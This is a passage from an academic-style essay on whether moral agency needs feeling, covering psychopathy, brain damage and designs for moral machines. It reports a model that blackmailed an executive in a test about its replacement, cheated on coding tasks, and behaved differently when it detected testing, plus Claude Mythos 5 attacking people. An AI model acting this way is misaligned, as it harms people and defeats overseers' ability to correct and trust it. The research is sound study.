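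In the best-known experiment, from 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He asked them about moral violations, such as hitting another child, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would not. The psychopaths did not make this distinction and seldom mentioned the victim's welfare. Surprisingly, they tended to say that both kinds of act would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. Blair suspected that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules.

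In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl repeated the test on 109 prisoners, in a format that made it harder to answer strategically. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished the two kinds of violation, but some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

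If psychopaths can detect wrongs, they may lack something else. Many researchers distinguish *cognitive* empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels, from *affective* empathy, which involves feeling something similar. On one common account, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Elisa Aaltola infers that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality but not be motivated by it, in which case they would still be moral agents, but bad ones. Or their problems may come from wider difficulties in governing their own behaviour.

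Blair's own theory is that most children naturally find signs of distress unpleasant and so learn to avoid causing it, but that this reaction is weak in psychopaths. The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how much this weakness could affect learning. If another child's scream gives most children feedback of 1, the value they learn for hitting approaches 1. For a child who gets feedback of only 0.1, it approaches 0.1, however many screams she hears. On this theory, she lacks an adequate teaching signal. Feeling normally supplies that signal in people, but designers might supply it to a machine in another way.

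### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies behind the lower forehead and helps connect emotion with decisions. Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied people in whom this region was damaged in adulthood. They often kept their intelligence and could discuss moral problems sensibly, but made disastrous choices in their own lives. They also showed little of the usual change in sweating when they saw disturbing pictures.

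Their moral judgments are largely normal, with some exceptions. In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage on both sides of the brain. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group of hidden villagers, the patients approved of the harmful act more often than other people did. They answered easier questions much as others did. In 2010 Young and colleagues found that nine such patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm someone, such as when a woman puts sugar in a friend's coffee believing it is poison.

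The groups are very small because this kind of damage is rare, and the injuries differ from patient to patient. It's also disputed whether the patients' answers to the hard dilemmas were mistakes, since a utilitarian might prefer them. Leniency towards a would-be poisoner is a clearer failure, and suggests that knowing about a harmful intention is not enough if the knowledge doesn't affect the evaluation.

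Damage in infancy seems to do more harm. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Unlike most people injured later, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit the idea that emotion matters most while a person is learning. Mr. Jaded, the teacher who still spots rudeness after his anger has faded, had many years to learn from that anger.

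None of these studies separates feeling from function. The damaged region also helps people compare how good their options are, so an injury can impair both the feeling and the comparison. To separate them, researchers would need to study people who lack only the feeling. The closest evidence is the laboratory finding that emotional reactions people don't notice can still affect how much they think a drink is worth.

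### Detection without feeling

Researchers can run a different kind of test on machines, which almost nobody thinks have feelings. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested how well artificial vision systems can predict what people feel when they look at pictures. They surveyed 180 models, and their main results come from 72 networks that were trained to recognise objects and had learned nothing from people's emotional responses.

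The researchers showed each network 900 images that people had rated for valence (how pleasant they were), arousal and beauty. They recorded the activity in each layer and looked for a weighted sum of it that matched the average human ratings. To test the weights, they set them using all but one image and then predicted that image's rating. They also used a second set of 562 images rated only for beauty.

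People disagree about pictures, so even a perfect model couldn't match the ratings exactly. Conwell and colleagues allowed for this with the formula:

share explained = (correlation between predicted and actual ratings)² / (reliability of the ratings)²

For valence, the average correlation was 0.663 and the reliability was 0.992, so the networks explained about 45% of the explainable variation. They explained 51% for arousal and 57% for beauty, with 61% for beauty in the second set. The average across all four was 53.5%, and the best purely visual model reached 73%. Trained networks always did better than the same networks with random weights, and their deepest layers gave the best predictions. The networks' success therefore depended on what they had learned about the visual world as well as on simple properties of the images.

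Much of the information that affects people's feelings is thus available to a system without feelings. But the researchers used human ratings to set the networks' final weights, so the networks still relied on people with feelings to learn how to evaluate the pictures. Premise 3 allows this, since a machine that learned from such people could still respond reliably without feeling anything itself.

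A more serious limitation is that the pleasantness of a picture is a poor guide to the moral value of what it shows. A photograph of an operation may be harder to look at than one of a swindler shaking a pensioner's hand. Recognizing the wrong in the second requires understanding what the handshake is for. The experiment is evidence that a system can detect emotional cues without feeling, but not that it can understand a situation like this.

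### Understanding without feeling

Semler argues that moral agency requires *access* consciousness, in which information is available for memory and reasoning, but not *phenomenal* consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something. Moral agency is more demanding than the sensitivity in premise 3, so if Semler is right, the premise should be easier to defend.

The argument covers four capacities that moral agency seems to require. The first is intentional action, which depends on beliefs, desires and intentions. Many of these have no particular feel. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the board need not feel any longing for it.

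Moral agents also need moral concepts, and pain is one of the hardest cases. Something that had never felt pain could not have the whole concept, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes behaviour. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, comparing moral emotions with colour vision. A blind person with a device that identifies light frequencies could reason about colours in many ways, but might miss connections that depend on how colours look, such as the one between blue and calm. Semler replies that the blind person could learn this connection from other people, and that it seems wrong to say they have no concept of blue.

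The third capacity is responding to moral reasons. Suppose taking a short route home would injure a bystander. An agent has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against that route, and go the longer way. It should also change its decision if the relevant facts change, for example if the bystander moves away. People often feel moved by a reason, but they can also act on one without feeling moved, and fear or frustration sometimes stops them from doing what they know is right.

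Finally, agents need moral understanding. Semler draws on Alison Hills, who lists abilities such as following another person's explanation, giving an explanation in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills does not mention feeling in any of these. People also understand things they have never experienced. For example, they can see why it might be wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what its suffering is like.

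Carissa Véliz would object that everyone in such examples has felt *something*. She holds that a being needs some experience of pleasure and pain to act competently in moral matters, though not of every kind of pain. Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative. But Semler thinks those who insist on feeling must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

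They could explain this by saying that experience is evidence of how much something matters. A woman who has burned her hand and been laughed at in public can compare the two. A machine would have to make this comparison from what people say and do. It could draw on reports of far more experiences than any one person has, but it might be at a disadvantage where reports are scarce, as with newborn babies.

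Semler also relies on philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly like humans but have no experiences. A zombie could admit that it had harmed someone, explain why this was wrong, and offer compensation. If zombies are conceivable, feeling is not part of what it means to function like a human. But zombies function like humans by definition, so the example doesn't show whether engineers could build a machine that functions this way without also producing feeling. It supports premise 3, about what matters for tracking, but not premise 4, about what machines can acquire.

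### Whether feelings suit their values

Even if a system without feelings could use the word "cruel" perfectly, its response might lack a connection to cruelty that human emotion has. Ballard raised this objection to Prinz's radar detector, arguing that a beep is an arbitrary sign, whereas disgust seems to suit foul things.

Ballard rejects the obvious explanation, which is that emotions motivate fitting behaviour, the way disgust makes people avoid rotten food. Ballard's reason is that the imaginary creature that is revolted by a beautiful view has all the usual motives of someone who admires it, and its feeling still seems wrong.

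A critic could reply that the case makes no sense, because an unpleasant feeling just is an urge to avoid something. Ballard answers with ordinary cases where feelings and urges don't match. A reader who pities Anna Karenina doesn't try to help her. A chain-smoker may feel compelled to light a fiftieth cigarette while expecting no pleasure from it. Regret and fond memory both make people dwell on the past, but only regret is painful. This last example is less convincing, because regret usually includes a wish that things had gone differently.

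The match between a feeling and the value it presents also seems to involve more than pleasant feelings for good things and unpleasant ones for bad things. If a creature's rage presented its object as foul instead of outrageous, Ballard thinks the pairing would be odd, even though both values are negative.

This is hard to explain by tracking alone, because any state could have had the function of detecting any value. Ballard tentatively suggests instead that emotions work somewhat like maps. A map represents distances on the ground with distances on paper, so it isn't an arbitrary sign. An emotion might similarly reproduce some feature of the value it represents. Ballard admits that nobody has yet worked out what the resemblance would be.

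The argument does not show that a machine needs feelings to track value. The creature judges the view correctly and acts as it should, and Ballard accepts that disgust could in principle represent almost anything. But a machine without feelings might lack a way of understanding value. If outrage resembles what is outrageous, someone who feels it may learn something about the value from the feeling itself, just as a traveller can read a distance from a map. A machine whose evaluation was just the number 0.9 would have to work this out from other information. The feeling person's advantage, however, depends on a resemblance that Ballard has yet to explain.

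### Motivation without feeling

Véliz also thinks that feeling makes people care, because imagining the pleasure or pain an act might cause moves them. Semler replies that a being without consciousness could still have desires, including the desire that others are well off. It might even be less selfish than people, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires. But Semler accepts that something else would have to motivate such a being, as feeling motivates humans.

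Railton proposes that a machine could model other people's states and give their goals *intrinsic* weight, counting them even when helping brings the machine nothing. Suppose a care robot can finish cleaning a room, which is worth 5 to its own task, or help a patient reach her phone, which is worth 8 to her. If the robot gives her goals a weight of 0.5, helping is worth 4 and it keeps cleaning, but at a weight of 1, helping is worth 8 and it stops to help.

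The robot can make this calculation without reliving the patient's frustration. Greene's prosecutor, who used his knowledge of the jurors to convict an innocent man, could understand people equally well and give their goals no intrinsic weight. On one reading, a psychopath is similar. But the weight a robot gives the patient's goal affects its decision only if it considers that goal. A robot focused on cleaning may never consider her, or may find a bad reason to discount her, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the real people it attacked. In humans, emotion can interrupt a task and change which considerations seem important.

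Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something that plays a similar role in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate", which is a pattern of activity in the model.

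These patterns respond to the meaning of a situation. When a user said he had taken Tylenol and felt great, the "terrified" pattern was much stronger if the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000, though only one digit had changed. In another conversation, someone asked for ways to keep young, lower-income players spending money in a game based on chance. The "angry" pattern stayed active while the model listed the harms and weakened after it refused. The researchers chose this example from the transcripts where the pattern was strongest, so it doesn't show how often the model responds this way.

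The patterns also relate to one another much as human emotions do. Those for fear and anxiety are close together, and those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. The main direction of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. A single pattern may be as arbitrary as a beep, but the relations between patterns are not arbitrary, so the whole set is slightly more like a map. This would not satisfy Ballard, because if a creature's pleasant and unpleasant feelings all changed places, the relations between them could stay much the same while every feeling presented the wrong kind of value.

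The researchers artificially strengthened or weakened the patterns to find out whether they affect behaviour. In one fictional test, an AI learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the AI used blackmail after the patterns were changed by the same modest amount.

| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail |
|---|---|
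| None | 22% |
| Stronger "desperate" pattern | 72% |
| Weaker "desperate" pattern | 0% |
| Stronger "calm" pattern | 0% |
| Weaker "calm" pattern | 66% |

The researchers used an early version of the model because the released version detected that it was being tested too often to blackmail anyone. In separate programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model's rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the "desperate" pattern was made much weaker to about 70% when it was made much stronger. The stronger pattern sometimes led the model to cheat without any sign of emotion in its text.

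Weakening the "nervous" pattern also made the model blackmail more often and express fewer moral reservations about it. This is a little like the suggestion that people need some unease to hold them back. But strengthening patterns that sound morally attractive did not always improve the model's behaviour. By default, the model politely disagreed with a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters, but it encouraged him when the "loving" pattern was strengthened. Copying the influence of emotions is therefore not enough for moral sensitivity, because the emotion also has to fit the situation.

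Sofroniew and colleagues describe several ways the model's emotion patterns differ from human emotion. The model has no racing heart or stress hormones. It uses the same patterns for itself, the user, and fictional characters, and the researchers found no lasting mood. The patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, though the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

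The researchers call these states "functional emotions" and say that their results don't show whether the model experiences anything. The model is a good example of emotion-like states directing behaviour without feeling only if it feels nothing. If it does feel something, its behaviour can't show what the unfeeling machine Coeckelbergh had in mind would do. The vision models are a safer example of a system without feelings, but they only predict ratings and never have to act on them. A better test would need a system that acts in morally demanding situations and is known to feel nothing. There is no accepted way to establish that a system feels nothing, just as Coeckelbergh saw no clear way to establish that a robot does have feelings.

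## What the emotion-based model offers the design of moral machines

Engineers can copy some of what emotions do without first deciding whether a machine could feel them. Emotions draw people's attention to what matters and store what people have learned about good and bad. People can also often tell when an emotion doesn't fit the situation. Designers have proposed machine versions of all this but have built little of it.

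### Finding what matters

A care robot carrying hot tea to a patient might have a thousand facts available, including the pattern on the cup, the time of the last bus and the tremor in the patient's hand. The tremor matters mainly because the tea is hot. A computer could check all 499,500 pairs of facts to see which matter together, but it could not check all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

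This difficulty grew out of the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Early AI programs represented the world in logical statements and had to infer what each action would change. To phone someone, such a program needed a statement that dialling a number doesn't change the number, and similar statements for countless other facts. Researchers later solved this by letting programs assume that things stay the same unless something acts on them. But Seager explains in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that a wider problem remains. A machine still has to work out which facts are relevant, and it seems unable to dismiss a fact safely without examining it first.

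Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions solve this problem for people. An emotion quickly makes a few features of a situation stand out from the rest, without consulting everything the person knows, much as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. People learn which situations call for which emotion from what de Sousa calls *paradigm scenarios*, which pair a type of situation with a normal response. Children pick these up from daily life, and stories and art later add to them.

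Seager gives the example of a pilot who sees a red warning light. Nobody is born afraid of red lights, but training has made this one trigger a strong evaluation that immediately takes over the pilot's attention. Seager thinks de Sousa's proposal also helps explain why people sometimes miss the obvious. He retells a story about a man who cleaned petrol tankers and lit a cigarette lighter to see how far the water had risen inside one of them. The man presumably knew that petrol vapour burns, but no fear stopped him from using the lighter.

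De Sousa believed that emotions detect values that exist in the world. Seager thinks that people project these values, as they do colours, but that what they project depends on *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal for good or ill, such as ground firm enough to walk on. He adds that animals whose feelings strayed too far from what mattered tended to die out. However, this ties emotions to survival more than to morality. Someone who watches a swindler rob a pensioner sees a wrong that poses no threat to them.

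Seager admits that nobody can yet say in detail how the brain directs attention to the right things. Cue learning may be part of the answer. A trained mapping doesn't search through all the facts, because each cue contributes its value as soon as it appears. In effect, the search took place during training. The robot could react at once to "hot liquid near an unsteady hand", but only if it had learned that combination.

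Emotion is not the only way to give a machine a sense of relevance. Seager cites GPT-3 as an example of a machine that lacks one; it answered that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Language models have since become far better at picking out what is relevant, though nobody designed emotions into them for this purpose. But a model can still fail to act on a morally relevant fact while doing something else, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked real people.

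An alarm that interrupted such a model would sometimes go off needlessly, and an accident that Seager describes shows why this matters. Engineers had disabled the emergency braking on one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars because it often braked for no good reason, such as for a plastic bag on the road. The car's software detected the need for emergency braking at the last second, but the car could not brake. The human overseer was distracted, and the car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road.

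False alarms are hard to avoid when the events to be detected are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 moments in a robot's work call for it to stop. If its alarm catches 99 of them but also goes off in 2% of the other moments, it produces 1,998 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 21 is genuine, and the robot's owners will be tempted to switch it off.

### One decision cycle

Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, describe how feelings could direct a machine's attention. Their architecture, called LIDA, grew out of a program that found new postings for US sailors. It follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner's information goes out to all the others. In the example of the tea, one cycle might go like this:

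1. The robot's sensors pick up simple features, and its perceptual memory recognises a cup, steam and a trembling hand. The same memory contains feelings, each of which is always positive or always negative and can be more or less active. A feeling of alarm becomes active.
2. Whatever is active enough enters a workspace, where it calls up related memories. The robot may recall a patient who scalded herself, and this memory brings its own bad feeling.
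3. Small programs combine all this into a model of the situation, which may be too large to consider at once.
4. Other small programs, called attention codelets, gather parts of the model into coalitions that compete for attention. Feelings add strength to the coalitions they belong to.
5. The winning coalition goes out to the whole system, which learns from it. Stronger feelings produce more learning, up to a point beyond which they interfere.
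6. The broadcast activates templates for possible actions, and feelings again add weight to some of them. The robot selects an action, such as putting the tea on the table, and carries it out.

Feelings affect several of these steps, and in step 4 they direct attention. Suppose the coalition "she asked for tea" has strength 0.6 and "hot tea, trembling hand" has strength 0.4. Without feelings, the robot attends to the request and hands over the cup. If alarm adds 0.3 to the second coalition, its strength rises to 0.7 and the robot attends to the trembling hand instead. Wallach and colleagues estimate that a human cycle takes about 300 milliseconds. Because cycles overlap, a person can complete five to ten every second.

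Unfamiliar situations often require deliberation over many cycles. In one example, an employee is tempted to copy Photoshop from her work computer to her own. A codelet proposes copying it, which starts a timer. The idea of copying calls up the rule against stealing, and a second codelet uses it to object, which stops the timer. A third supports copying because she would use the program mostly for work, and the timer starts again. If it runs out before another objection, she will probably copy the program. Each codelet weakens whenever it wins attention, and the timer is set for less time at each restart, so the debate is unlikely to go on forever.

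These devices make a decision likely regardless of which side is right. An objection weakens with repetition even if it hasn't been answered, so a strong enough temptation can outlast it. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering other people's needs, and they describe the model itself as "morally neutral".

The design offers a way to combine written principles with trained responses. If the agent applies the rule against stealing to software often enough, it may form a category for unlicensed copying and attach bad feelings to it. The written principle is then part of the agent's cue-to-value mapping, and the category can keep a proposal to make such a copy from arising at all.

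The robot will detect moral facts only if someone designs codelets that are sensitive to them. Wallach and colleagues expect some of these codelets to respond to facial and vocal expressions, which are proxies for harm. The architecture specifies what happens after the robot detects a moral cue but leaves most of the detection problem unsolved.

### Learning values among people

Balkenius and colleagues propose that a robot learn moral cues by growing up among people. They argue that it would need seven abilities, which the table illustrates with their example of a robot that sees one person hit another.

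| Ability | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Bodily values | Internal variables and simulated hormones give the robot a first measure of what is good or bad for itself |
| Development | The robot builds on these values through a long history of dealing with people |
| Social emotions | It responds to the victim's cry, face or posture, and comes to expect praise or blame |
| Observational learning | It lowers the value of hitting without having hit anyone |
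| Causal perception | It works out from the movements who hurt whom |
| Learning consequences | It remembers what a blow leads to |
| Understanding goals | It infers what each person was trying to do, so it can tell helping from hindering |

Research on human perception suggests that people can infer a lot about causes from simple movements. In a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, most people who watched geometric shapes move around a screen described them as characters with intentions and emotions. In a later experiment, people watched scenes in which a fireball harmed an object, and chose which of two actions was more severe. A model based on physical factors, such as force and distance, predicted 80% of their choices.

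To infer goals, the robot would use a *generative model*, which predicts how someone with a given goal would behave. Balkenius and colleagues write this as B = G(s, φ), where B is the behaviour, s is the observable situation and φ includes the hidden goal. The robot would work backwards from the behaviour to the goal that best explains it. If a man's path across a room fits the goal of reaching a chair, the robot can infer that moving the chair away would hinder him. Human infants can do something similar. In a 2007 study, babies of six and ten months watched a character try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down, and the babies strongly preferred the one that pushed it up.

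Balkenius and colleagues argue that such a robot will recognise moral situations again because it learned about them from its own experience. This is too optimistic, since the robot may recognise only the cry that went with the harm. They admit that it might never learn why a community considers it terrible to raise a flag upside down, because that depends on what the flag symbolises. The robot they describe also has no language, although adding it would help. People are imperfect models too, so the robot's values will depend on where it learns them.

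### Values as concepts with feelings attached

A machine that is meant to learn human values and act on them needs a definition of a value. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that preferences are not a good enough definition. In one experiment, children point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray of five even though they understand the rule. A machine that inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

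A list of preferences also gives little guidance when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this impractical, and Congress declared the airways public, a decision the Supreme Court upheld in 1946. To predict that people would accept the change, a machine would need to know what they wanted from owning land. If they wanted somewhere to live and farm undisturbed, an aeroplane passing high overhead would hardly interfere with that.

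Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. Positive or negative feelings become attached to these concepts and may encode how much future reward the brain expects. The feelings can depend on context. For example, rats usually dislike very salty tastes but like them when short of salt.

A Google DeepMind agent that learned to play 49 Atari games provides some evidence that a machine can form such groupings. In its internal representation of *Space Invaders*, screens that looked different but offered similar prospects of reward were often close together. A learner might group a false party invitation with a beaten dog in the same way, but only if both lowered its reward.

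To use this definition, a machine would first find out what a person experiences as rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them. It could use the map to predict how she would judge a new situation and to evaluate its own plans. For example, if she would object to a machine altering her brain to make her easier to satisfy, the machine would have to reject that plan.

This protection is only as good as the person's values. Katherine's map would attach strong negative feelings to two men kissing, and such a concept is a value under Sotala's definition. When a person's values conflict, the machine could predict how she would resolve the conflict through reflection. Sotala also suggests that it might nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy, if her existing values permit this. But if she cares little about her own independence, her values might permit a lot of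 nudging.

An accurate map doesn't guarantee good motives either, since Greene's prosecutor could have used one to manipulate the jury. Sotala also acknowledges that his account focuses more on what people like than on what they want, although the two can differ, as in addiction. He adds that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher aims and isn't specific enough to make new predictions.

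### Training with rewards, or building sentiments in

Julia Haas, a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats assigning value as a basic function of the mind, alongside reasoning and feeling. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* reports her argument that the mind chooses what to attend to based on the value it assigns, and that it can do this for abstract things such as justice as well as for food or fire. If moral judgment relies on the same process, researchers could study it by giving artificial agents rewards and observing what they learn.

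Haas proposes to do this in small simulated worlds, including one where an agent learns to balance profit against fair dealing. That world draws on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is $10 and the partner rejects any offer below $3. An agent rewarded only with money will learn to offer $3, which might look like a modest concern for fairness, but it will offer nothing if the partner loses the power to refuse.

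Designers could also reward fairness itself, as Mao, Haas and colleagues did with their penalty for inequality. If the penalty is three-quarters of the gap between the two shares, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, while an equal split is worth 5, so the agent shares equally even if its partner can't refuse. If the penalty is only a quarter of the gap, keeping all $10 is worth 7.5, so the agent keeps it.

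Mao and colleagues note that researchers could in principle also give their test of cost sensitivity to people, which would allow a direct comparison. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the moral alignment of agents that make a series of decisions. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) takes virtues as the starting point for artificial moral cognition.

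A Confucian proposal gives the designer a larger role. Social robots would start with artificial versions of four moral sentiments: commiseration, shame or disgust, respect and deference, and a sense of right and wrong. Mengzi thought all people have the beginnings of these. His best-known example is the alarm anyone would feel at suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. The proposal rejects empathy as a model for robots. One reason to agree is that a robot that shares someone's feelings can also come to share her unjustified anger, whereas commiseration involves concern for her.

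Built-in commiseration could protect a robot from some bad lessons. If onlookers cheer while someone beats a dog, a robot that learns only from their reactions will learn to approve of the beating. A robot that already treats an animal's distress as bad has another teaching signal to weigh against the cheering. But designers would still have to decide what counts as distress, what a robot should be ashamed of, and whom it should defer to, since deferring to the onlookers would reintroduce their mistake.

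These designs have reached very different stages:

| Design | What researchers have built or tested |
|---|---|
| LIDA | Its predecessor assigned sailors to postings, and parts of LIDA run, but the codelets for noticing moral facts do not exist |
| Balkenius and colleagues' robot | Some component methods exist, but the complete moral robot is only an outline |
| Sotala's value learner | A proposal |
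| Haas's simulated worlds | A proposal, though Mao and colleagues trained and tested related agents |
| The four Confucian sentiments | A proposal |

No experiment compares a complete emotion-based design with an ordinary one. Researchers could run one by giving two otherwise identical agents the same task and examples, and adding the emotion-like component to only one. The component would be useful if that agent detected more of the wrongs that were absent from training, without stopping much more often for no reason.

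### Reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions

Whichever design they choose, engineers should expect some of the machine's evaluations to be wrong. People's emotions are sometimes wrong too, because they reflect biased upbringings and bad moods. In *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, Hutton argues that emotions give people moral knowledge despite these errors, because people don't have to believe everything their emotions suggest. If they notice reasons to doubt what an emotion suggests and suspend judgment, their beliefs can be much more reliable than their emotions.

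Suppose a woman has 100 moral emotions, of which 70 are fitting. Warning signs lead her to set aside 24 of the 30 unfitting ones, but also 10 of the fitting ones.

| | Fitting | Unfitting | Total | Share fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions she has | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| Emotions she sets aside | 10 | 24 | 34 | 29% |
| Emotions she relies on | 60 | 6 | 66 | about 91% |

If she trusted every emotion, 70% of her beliefs would be true. Heeding the warnings raises this to about 91%, although her emotions are no better than before. The warnings help because they accompany 80% of her unfitting emotions and only 14% of her fitting ones. If they accompanied half of each, she would be left with 35 fitting emotions and 15 unfitting ones, and 70% of her beliefs would still be true.

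Hutton describes several kinds of warning. Someone may feel embarrassed about her own anger, or doubt whether a remark was really an insult. She may be irritable for a poor reason, such as a neighbour's lawnmower whining all morning. Her emotion may conflict with her beliefs, as when she is angry at one person for something she considers innocent in another. Finally, other people may react differently.

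These signs can help even when they are quite fallible. In one of Hutton's examples, Amina has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting. Negative feelings about her own emotions lead her to set aside 160 of the 200 unfitting ones and 40 of the fitting ones, so 760 of her remaining 800 beliefs, or 95%, are true. When she also heeds her feelings of doubt, she sets aside 32 more unfitting emotions and 8 more fitting ones, which raises her reliability to 98.9%.

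The second improvement depends on the generous assumption that embarrassment and doubt are independent warnings of Amina's unfitting emotions, so that doubt catches 80% of those that embarrassment missed. In a real person, the two warnings may well fail together. For example, a man who has never questioned his contempt for beggars will probably feel neither embarrassed nor doubtful about it.

Hutton makes a similar assumption about other people. If you and a friend each have an independent 95% chance of noticing a warning when an emotion is unfitting, the chance that at least one of you notices is 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%. But friends often share an upbringing and so miss the same warnings.

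Hutton accepts that his solution doesn't work for everyone. Some people never learn to notice the signs, and others have too few signs to notice. People whose emotions are badly out of line with moral truth, perhaps because of how they were raised, can't gain moral knowledge from them. His account also concerns belief, where suspending judgment is always an option. The woman in the table suspends judgment 34 times in 100, but a robot that did the same would still have to do something. If it can't decide whether a patient's refusal of medicine is a free choice, it could wrong her either by giving her the medicine or by withholding it.

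### Warning signs for machines

Hutton writes about people, but most of his warning signs have possible counterparts in machines. The closest counterpart to doubt is an estimate of uncertainty. A network might output a probability of 0.55 that an act is wrong, and its designers could have it request help whenever the probability falls between 0.1 and 0.9. This should catch many borderline cases if the probabilities are accurate.

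A network trained on moral labels estimates how people would label an act. If everyone who supplied the labels condemned two men kissing, the network may give a probability of 0.99 that the kiss is wrong. This would accurately predict how those people would label the kiss, even though the kiss isn't wrong.

Designers could also train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, much as a person might treat a friend's surprised look. Whether this works depends on why the models make mistakes. Suppose three models each judge 1,000 acts as wrong or not wrong, and each makes 100 mistakes. The table compares a case where all the mistakes are independent with one where 80 of each model's mistakes come from errors in their shared training data and the other 20 are independent.

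| | All mistakes independent | 80 mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right | 729 | 861 |
| All three are wrong | 1 | 80 |
| They disagree | 270 | 59 |

If the mistakes are independent, unanimous verdicts are right 99.9% of the time. If the models share most of their mistakes, this falls to about 91%, barely better than one model alone. They also disagree less often, so someone who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse set. Using models from different companies may not help much if they were all trained on similar text.

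Deliberate review can sometimes catch a shared error. A reviewer could ask the machine to judge the same kiss between a man and a woman, then to name a morally relevant difference between the two cases. This could reveal a prejudice even if every model had learned it, because the prejudice conflicts with other things they have learned. But the review may also produce excuses, like the ones Claude Mythos 5 gave for continuing its attack. A separate system with no stake in finishing the task would be a safer reviewer, though a copy of the same model might still share its prejudices.

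The emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest a counterpart to bad moods. A monitor could pause the model when the "desperate" pattern, which made the model more likely to blackmail and cheat, became unusually strong. Designers would first need to know how often the pattern is strong during harmless work. Otherwise, false alarms might lead them to disable the monitor, as Uber disabled automatic emergency braking in its self-driving test cars to avoid erratic braking.

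The consequences of an action are a more independent check. When a LIDA agent acts, it also creates an "expectation codelet", which draws attention to any difference between the predicted result and what happens. If the care robot expects a patient to drink her tea and she burns her hand, the burn counts against its judgment regardless of its training labels. This check works best when the harm is visible and soon follows the action. A robot that helps a swindler may detect no difference, because the customer may be satisfied, as the robot predicted.

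Any such check will share some of the mistakes it is meant to catch, but designers can choose checks that are likely to fail in different cases. One model could learn from onlookers' judgments, another from the reactions of the people an act affects, and a third from what happens to those people months later. If an office tolerates cheating, the first model may rate it as acceptable while the other two rate it as wrong. All three could still miss harm to animals or future generations, because none of this feedback comes from them.

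When the checks disagree, the machine could ask someone for advice, as Railton suggests. A person whose verdicts trained the machine will probably confirm any mistake it learned from her, so it should also ask the person whom the action would affect, who is more likely to object.
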